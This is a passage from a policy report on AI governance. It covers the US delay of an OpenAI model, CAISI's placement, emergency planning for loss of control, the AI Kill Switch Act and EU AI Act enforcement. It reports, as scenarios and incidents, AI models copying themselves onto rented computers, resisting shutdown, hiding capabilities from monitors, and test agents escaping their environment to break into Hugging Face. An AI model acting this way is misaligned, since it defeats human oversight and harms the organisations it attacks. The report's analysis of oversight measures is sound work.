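The government slowed the release of OpenAI's next model without issuing an order. On 26 June a developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. The company called this a short-term step. Mondaq does not name the developer, but the date and terms match Conner's account of GPT-5.6.

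A week later the model was still on hold, and OpenAI was in daily technical discussions about its release, according to a source who spoke to Axios. OpenAI could not see the government's talks with Anthropic, so it could not learn from them what officials would accept. The government later approved the release. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the delay and the approval.

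A request can be better than an order for a developer that wants a quick solution, because the two sides can adjust the terms as they learn more. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, so it probably didn't feel free to refuse. A request also leaves no licence condition or signed letter for a court to review. The public can't tell which official asked for the delay or what evidence ended it.

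### Agreeing the rules in advance

Hoefer points out that when officials act case by case, each decision becomes a precedent, and the precedents can start to work like a rule nobody debated. Officials can avoid this by stating in advance what would lead them to act.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

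- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone can find out about it.

A government could attach an action to each level. A developer might only have to notify the testing agency of a minor bypass, but might have to suspend the model after a severe one. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. Officials could still have disagreed, but they would have had to explain which score they thought was wrong.

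The companies should not set the levels alone, because the scale would apply to their own products. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could publish technical limits in an existing export-control category for newly controlled items. All developers would then face the same rule, whereas the June order left comparable OpenAI models on the market.

### How CAISI lost influence

CAISI's leadership was unstable before the June action. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. A government can reasonably worry about a former employee of one developer overseeing tests of all developers' models, but it should resolve that concern before the appointment, perhaps by having the director recuse themselves from decisions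 about a former employer.

The centre also had to compete with people who could reach the President directly. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times and based mostly on unnamed sources, reports that Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross often wanted more scrutiny of AI companies, while Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for less. In May Sacks persuaded Trump to drop an order that would have subjected models to a longer government review, and Trump later signed the slimmer Order 14409.

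The White House says its policy promotes American innovation while supporting safe deployment and protecting national security. Trump also argues that the country must develop AI quickly to stay ahead of China. These are legitimate considerations for a president, but they don't explain why CAISI's findings should be kept from the public when they contain no secrets.

Britain's AISI has no regulatory power either, but it appears to have more influence. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so she can take an alarming result straight to the prime minister. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work.

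This is a good arrangement, but it depends on individuals. A new prime minister could choose another adviser, and AISI would lose its most direct access to the prime minister without any change in the law. The double role could also compromise AISI's independence, because an adviser who has helped shape the prime minister's AI policy may find it awkward to publish a result that makes the policy look mistaken.

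### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times reports that the force's charter names three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

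Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The reported names include nobody from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, though the published lists may be incomplete.

The Force reports to Trump and Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to Hindustan Times, it will examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services. Its report to the President must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. The 120-day deadline falls on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or 12 February if counted from the first formal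 meeting.

By mid-November the Force had mostly made public statements and asked agencies to act, for example on incident reporting. Other departments had begun to organise around it. The Justice Department publicly announced its AI task force on 5 November and made it the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review says prosecutors should notify the Justice Department task force, when it asks, before opening an AI investigation or bringing charges.

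*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Trump had declined a similar idea before the task force existed. The Wall Street Journal article reports that Demis Hassabis of Google had proposed a body modelled on the one that oversees American brokerage firms. Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk objected that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

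There is a good case for central coordination. In June the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA and several White House offices took part in the dispute. Anthropic believed one part of the government had approved Fable, and then another part forced it offline. One body with a clear mandate could collect the evidence, settle disagreements between agencies and give developers a single answer. It could also spot connections a single department would miss, for instance between a hacking tool and the water supply.

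The Force has no basis in statute, however, so the President can dissolve it, change its members or ignore its report. It can coordinate powers that agencies already have but can't create new ones, so it would not resolve the legal doubts about the June order. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

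The Force's membership could also bias its decisions. According to the Wall Street Journal article, Sacks's venture firm holds stakes in SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, and in many AI start-ups. The Force could reduce this risk by publishing its members' financial interests and excluding outside participants from decisions about particular companies.

### Where CAISI should sit

Members of Congress have considered moving CAISI. Transformer reports that the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act would move it to another part of the Commerce Department, and some members have discussed transferring it to the Department of Energy, Defense or State.

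| Location | Advantage | Conflict of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, as now | Scientific reputation and experience of working with industry | The Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth |
| Elsewhere in the Commerce Department | Could be closer to the secretary | The growth mission remains; a role in licensing auditors could make developers more guarded |
| Department of Energy | National security resources and supercomputers | It has a computing agreement with AI companies, so CAISI would test its partners' models |
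| Department of Defense | Military expertise | It buys AI from the developers and is in litigation with one of them |
| Department of State | Diplomatic expertise | Officials might hold back a finding that could upset a negotiation |
| Independent agency | No parent department with other aims | Few built-in conflicts, but it might lack a voice in the cabinet |

CAISI was left out of the June action because nobody was required to ask for its view, and that could happen in any department. The conflict at the Commerce Department is real, but it does not explain the action. Although the department promotes American business, it imposed the harshest restriction any US agency had yet placed on an AI model.

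A transfer would also disrupt the centre's work while staff changed buildings, security systems and managers. The Defense Department looks like the worst choice now, because Anthropic would have to give unreleased models to a department it is fighting in court. The Department of Energy has the strongest practical case, because it has the secure computers and experts on nuclear secrets that CAISI needs. Congress would have to separate the testers from the officials who manage partnerships with AI companies.

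Writing CAISI into law is worthwhile wherever in government it is placed, but the AI Security and Innovation Act would still not guarantee the centre a role in a decision like the one on 12 June.

Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to obtain a written assessment from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before restricting a model, and to explain any decision to depart from it. In an emergency, the Secretary could act first and receive the assessment within two or three days. CAISI would publish a summary without the classified details. The law could also give CAISI's director a fixed term, although the President's power to dismiss officials limits how much Congress can protect the director.

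This would leave the political decision with someone voters can hold responsible, and would take little time. In June more than a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, and CAISI seems to have already tested the model.

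## Preparing for an AI emergency

The June 2026 action was easy in one respect, because officials could reach Anthropic and the company could switch off its own models. In an emergency, a dangerous system might be running on computers that its developer doesn't control, and officials might have only hours to act. They would have to rely on the staff, contacts and legal powers they already had.

### Two ways to plan

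Governments usually plan for disasters by listing threats, estimating the likelihood and impact of each, and preparing for the ones at the top of the list. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The ranking was sound, since a pandemic did come, but the disease was COVID-19. As Mengesha and colleagues recount, the preparations failed because the planners had not expected people to spread the disease without symptoms, and isolating people who feel ill can't stop that kind of spread.

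In the other approach, planners write many different scenarios and look for capabilities that would help in most of them or protect cheaply against the worst. For pandemics, this might have favoured mass testing and contact tracing, which work against many infections.

Experts' forecasts of AI progress differ so widely that AI threats are hard to rank by likelihood. The UK's risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. It treats AI as a long-running pressure on society rather than a possible sudden emergency.

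But a government with limited money can't ignore likelihood altogether. If planners give every scenario equal weight, the choice of scenarios determines the result, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that US planners used in the mid-2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

The two approaches can work together. The UK supplements its ranking with a National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 examined 23 capabilities for responding to emergencies. It has no set of AI scenarios to test them against, but Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to build one.

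### From scenarios to capabilities

The method has six steps:

1. Choose the classes of threat, of which the pilot used four.
2. For each class, choose three yes-or-no dimensions and write a scenario for every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios. For loss of control, the dimensions are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has repeatedly improved itself. If several scenarios fit one combination, planners use the more severe.
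3. List the capabilities a government might need, each as a function and a target.
4. Put each capability through three yes-or-no gates for each scenario. It is *applicable* if the scenario creates a need for it, *deployable* if a competent government could improvise it in time, and *necessary* if the response would fail without it.
5. Score the capability from 1 to 3 for effectiveness, and from 1 to 3 for externalities, meaning the harm that using it would cause.
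6. Choose a decision rule, and count the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

The scores are not added together, so if a capability would end the crisis but badly hurt bystanders, a good average can't obscure the harm.

### A model on rented computers

In the earlier example, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Access to the model is concentrated, the harm is tangible, and the model has not improved itself. The example assumes the lowest of the three severity levels, a threat to one country. The timeline and ratings here are illustrative.

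Raters are assessing the government's ability to order a cloud company to stop a workload. The copy starts running on Monday, but nobody has noticed, so even a well-prepared government would not know to act. On Tuesday the developer discovers the copy and calls officials. Raters assess the capability as if the government used it on Tuesday, because by then the order is needed, officials have a reason to give it, and a company can carry it out.

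The order would stop the only copy, so its effectiveness is rated 3. The company might also have to disconnect some innocent customers, so externalities are rated 2. The order is unnecessary if the cloud company would stop the workload when asked, but necessary if its lawyers would insist on a legal demand. The raters here assume the lawyers would insist, and they record that assumption.

In one hypothetical emergency, an AI model copies itself to providers in two other countries on Thursday, after which an order to the first company would no longer end the crisis. The government therefore has until Wednesday night to improvise the capability it needs to respond. It can't pass a law by then, so officials have to prepare any capability that requires a new law in advance.

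For comparison, suppose that a capability for coordinating the relevant agencies and companies is also necessary, with an effectiveness of 2 and externalities of 1.

| Decision rule | Condition | Order to stop the workload | Bringing agencies and companies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Passes | Fails |
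| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Worst case | As load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival | Fails | Fails |

A government that worries most about misusing its own power might choose "do no harm" and never prepare the order. In this scenario, it would bring everyone together quickly but have no way to make the cloud company act.

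### What the pilot found

The rankings are tentative because Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of their 65 capabilities and had slightly fewer scenarios than the 32 their design implies.

Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under every rule except "decisive only", because coordination helps in most crises but seldom resolves one. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment passed in 32%, the highest share.

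Some loss-of-control scenarios needed nearly all the rated capabilities, so a government that builds half of them may get much less than half the protection. Governments were also less able to improvise in these scenarios. The gap between the capabilities needed in a crisis and those a government could produce on the spot was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks.

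The scenarios that threatened human survival required only one family of capabilities that lesser catastrophes did not: the ability to contain computing, models, deployment and infrastructure. Preparing for the worst case may therefore require only a short list of capabilities, although the other 52 could lengthen it.

### Why speed matters

Loss of control gets harder to reverse as an AI system spreads. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends immediate spending on resilience to limit what an AI could attack.

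Michael Vermeer of RAND examined technical ways to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world, including building another AI to hunt it down. He concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that the hunting AI might also get out of control. His analysis is preliminary, but it strengthens the case for stopping a rogue AI before it spreads beyond one company's machines.

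Preventing the copy would be better still. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), recommends that governments help protect model weights and the techniques behind them.

### What has to exist beforehand

For each kind of crisis, one agency needs to know that it is in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming it in advance, which takes few resources. They found that no UK body was responsible for working out which AI capabilities government departments collectively need. The US Super Intelligence Force could settle which agency leads, but it has no emergency powers of its own.

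The lead agency then needs contacts at developers, cloud companies and allied regulators, as well as channels to rival governments. For the model on rented computers, officials would need to reach a duty engineer who answers at night, can identify the right machines and has permission to stop them. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, although they needed them in place beforehand.

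Many of the experts the US government would need in an AI emergency work outside it. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study by the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the government could bring them in quickly. Even the government's faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret-level security clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and can't get a clearance.

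The three most promising hiring routes each have a drawback:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow people and share the cost with their employer, but not from for-profit companies, which include the main AI developers.
- Agencies can appoint outside experts and consultants from companies, but these appointees may not do work that regular employees already do.
- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work but have no way to share the cost, so an engineer might have to accept a large pay cut.

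The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would get their clearances in advance, train together and keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up. They would have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. A cheaper option is to pay contractors a retainer to be available immediately, but the government would have to sign the contracts before a crisis.

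A reserve would do more to solve the delays than the conflicts of interest. The people who best understand an escaped model probably work for the company that built it, and many own shares or options in it. The company will also want them during the crisis. Engineers from a competitor would have less reason to protect the developer, but the developer would have good reason to keep its secrets from them. Another reason for the government to have permanent staff is that they could make the decisions, while the company's own engineers would only explain the system.

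### China's four-phase system

China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for earthquakes, accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI entered this system. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention.

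In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and into four levels of severity. They recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong and review their response afterwards.

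Officials and companies therefore have a common sequence to follow, including recovery, which AI plans can easily neglect. But Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophic risks underdeveloped. Existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. The guidelines are also written for companies that provide AI services, so they probably fit a faulty chatbot better than an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory.

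Zhang and colleagues propose that China require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures at each threshold. This would improve the first two phases more than the last two. Zhang and colleagues say they care more about preventing emergencies than responding to them.

### Exercises

RAND has run a series of exercises in which participants play the US National Security Council's most senior committee and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency". Repeating a scenario helps to distinguish problems that every group has from the habits of one group.

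Such exercises let leaders rehearse their decisions, but the exercises can't show whether a cloud company would find the right machines or how long the order would take to reach it. Testing that requires the duty officers and engineers to practise too, preferably without knowing the date in advance. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the reservists it proposes take part in regular joint exercises, so that they don't meet for the first time in a crisis.

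### Emergency powers under existing US law

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most obvious US law to use in an AI emergency. It lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The Act's definition of national defence, quoted in the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would almost certainly qualify.

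The Defense Production Act is most useful for obtaining goods, services and information. The government could plausibly use it to put its own orders for computing or security services ahead of other customers'. It might also demand information from AI companies, as President Biden did in a 2023 executive order that used the Act to make them report on their training and safety tests. President Trump later rescinded that order.

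The Defense Production Act is harder to use for ordering a company to stop a model. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Congress designed the Act's main powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories. Legal experts told Courthouse News that a company can object that it doesn't already make the product the government wants, or that the terms are unreasonable. The government could dispute these objections, but a lawsuit may last far longer than the emergency.

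Other laws look weaker. According to an analysis in Lawfare, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act to make AI companies submit to government vetting would require stretched readings that courts would probably reject. The Defense Production Act would also be an unstable basis, according to the same analysis. Judges might allow more in a real emergency than for routine vetting, but officials can't count on that.

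The export-control letter of June 2026 worked within hours because Anthropic ran the models and chose to comply. Such a letter would do little about a copy of a model on someone else's computers.

All but four sections of the Defense Production Act are also temporary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A stopgap funding law moved their expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). A plan that depends on these sections could lose its legal basis if Congress doesn't renew them in time.

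### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a clear power to order an AI system to be slowed or shut down.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has two main tests for coverage. The computing used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would update these definitions every year.

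Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
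- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

After one of these incidents, the Homeland Security Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then check.

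The maximum penalty is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the $20 million penalty would be almost 15 times that. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might decide to pay it while challenging the order.

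The bill has a more basic gap when the model runs on rented computers. The Secretary could order the developer to act, but the cloud company owns the machines. The bill would give the Secretary no power to order that company to stop the workload unless it also met the coverage tests.

### Whether it would cover the Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not apply to that breach. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

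The exclusion exists because testers deliberately provoke models into deceiving people or resisting shutdown, and would otherwise have to report every successful test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), the models had escaped the test environment and reached the internet. A lawyer could therefore argue that the attack took place outside the test. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

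The model was also unreleased, and Broadband Breakfast notes that covered systems are those a company offers to others. But the technology is defined only by the cost of computing. A court could find that OpenAI is covered because of the products it sells, and that its duties extend to its unreleased models.

A third dispute could arise over whether the agents pursued an unintended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that by most accounts the system did what someone had directed it to do. OpenAI had directed it to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face.

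Congress could settle most of this by making the exclusion end once a system affects anything outside the test environment, and by explicitly naming unreleased models. Even then, an order would not have stopped this attack, because Hugging Face had contained it before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause. But the order could have required OpenAI to suspend the remaining agents and preserve the evidence.

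### Abuse and needless shutdowns

Anyone who can shut down an AI system can also threaten to do so for the wrong reasons. On 24 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) describes what was in effect a threat to use an emergency law to remove a developer's safeguards.

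Governments also tend to find new uses for broad powers. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most such intervention, but the Act's broad definition of national defence supports his point.

Planning by capability doesn't remove this danger. Mengesha and colleagues assume that a government acts in good faith when they judge whether it would use a capability. But if a government uses AI to take power illegitimately, a well-rehearsed shutdown order could help it disable a rival's systems.

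A mistaken shutdown could also do serious harm, because hospitals, banks and network defenders may depend on the model. The bill's sponsors want a graduated response, from slowing a system to stopping it, which would make a false alarm less harmful. The bill would require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the option of switching to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But the section on emergency orders requires only that action be "proportionate".

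Thierer doubts that the government could use the power fast enough to stop an intrusion, and thinks officials are more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires. He may be right about speed if officials wait for a crisis to learn how to use the power, but that is as much a reason to hold exercises as to oppose the bill. Supporters reply that reliable controls make it safer to move quickly. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

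The bill has several safeguards. The Secretary must report each order to Congress. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and expect an answer within five days, and it can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The request doesn't suspend the order, which is sensible, because otherwise any company could delay a shutdown by filing one.

The limits on when the Secretary can issue an order are less well designed. The Secretary can't act until an incident has happened, even if testers have good evidence that one is coming. But the definition of loss of control has no minimum level of harm, so a coding agent that disobeys a minor instruction might qualify. Congress could require a minimum level of harm and allow a short-term order when there is strong evidence that serious harm is imminent.

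The bill also does not specify when an order ends. Congress could make each order lapse after a week or two unless a court extended it. The Secretary could still act at once in an emergency but would have to show a judge the evidence to keep an order in force.

A separate bill to renew the Defense Production Act, H.R. 7688 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would limit some of the Act's powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would make the powers harder to use in an ordinary contract dispute, but the protection is modest because the President declares national emergencies.

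In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the session ended on 3 January 2027.

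## Enforcing rules on AI developers

Officials usually enforce rules by asking a developer for documents, testing its model, telling it what to change and fining it if it refuses. These steps are slower than emergency orders, which officials rarely need. EU law has allowed all four steps for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. California and New York can fine developers but can't demand to test a model. China reviews AI services before the public can use them.

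### One EU case from start to finish

Suppose the European Commission suspects that a developer has released a powerful model with weak protection against misuse by hackers. The case could go through four steps:

1. Request for information. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, the Commission can ask for the documents a developer has to keep and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a misleading answer.
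2. Evaluation. Article 92, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, lets the AI Office test the model if the answers are insufficient. The Office can also test one of the most capable models to investigate a "systemic" risk, meaning a large-scale danger across the EU. It has to consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, before it starts.
3. Measures. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, the Commission can ask the developer to meet its duties, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
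4. Fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Breaking the rules, ignoring a request or measure, and refusing access to a model can all lead to a fine.

The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, so developers can't safely treat these requests as optional. A developer can also settle by offering, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

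The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out in detail how evaluations and fines work. Officials can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and this access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see what officials ask the model. A testing agency that depends on voluntary access can request these things but can't require them.

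The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with any AI developer or has had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who turns out not to be independent.

Fining a developer takes time. The Commission has to send its preliminary findings, show the developer the evidence and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. These periods protect the developer's right to a defence, but even a two-year case might end after the developer had replaced the model several times.

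In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. If a model is dangerous but its developer has followed every rule, officials would have to rely on Article 93 instead. A developer might argue in court that an implementing regulation can't add a power that the Act doesn't mention.

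PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, since his firm represents model developers in the EU and saw the process first-hand.

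One set of requests went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

Lawyers describe the requests as binding, but Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some other AI products, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request, though they can be liable for a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such exception for developers of general-purpose models. It requires them to supply the information, and Article 101 provides for a fine if they don't. The requests look binding based on the text of these articles alone, although a developer might cite the title to argue otherwise.

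The Commission's public tone then hardened. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their house in order and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their agents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary statements inadequate. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

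Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked complete information. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). An evaluation might uncover incidents that developers have missed, if testers could examine the developers' monitoring as well as their models.

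Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible later, although some news reports called the October requests an investigation. In late November the Commission was still gathering information and had announced no evaluation, restriction or fine.

An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges EU leaders to use every step up to fines and removal from the market. It also points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

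Staffing probably limits how well the EU AI Office can enforce its rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also helped write the open letter, so the report and the letter are not independent assessments. But four months after the Office gained its powers, its small staff had answers from every major developer to read and had published no test results of its own to compare them with.

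### Whether the Act covers a model still being tested

Whether the AI Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents could decide the first case. The Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and some of the agents were being tested when they attacked outside organisations. Hardwareluxx reports that legal experts therefore doubt that the Act applies.

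A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The purpose of the exclusion supports this reading, since it lets developers experiment without regulators watching every step on the assumption that experiments stay in the laboratory.

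The wording is less helpful to the Commission. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent that breaks out by accident hardly fits that definition. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer the questions voluntarily and still contest a fine on this ground.

The Commission could avoid part of the dispute by looking at released models. If the same monitoring weaknesses affected a model the company sells in Europe, officials could base the case on that model and use the test incident only as evidence.

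### California and New York

The two states' laws resemble each other, partly because New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same group |
| What they owe | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | A published safety framework, reports on models and incidents, and information for a new state AI office |
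| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; the AI office, in the Department of Financial Services, oversees the reports |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws let a developer write its own safety framework. California can then penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its framework. This is easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, because a court can compare what the company promised with what it did. But it may encourage vague promises. For example, a company that promises to "consider" delaying a dangerous model doesn't break that promise if it considers a delay and releases the model anyway.

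Neither state can order an evaluation like the one in Article 92. An attorney general can demand documents in an investigation and hire experts to read them, but would usually rely on tests the company chose.

### China's review before release

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots for the general public. The developer assesses its model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there can test the service themselves before passing the file to the national administration. The developer should not open the service to the public until the process is complete.

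A 2024 technical document from the standards committee TC260 sets out tests for the assessment. The developer has to test the model on 1,000 questions drawn at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The last test stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

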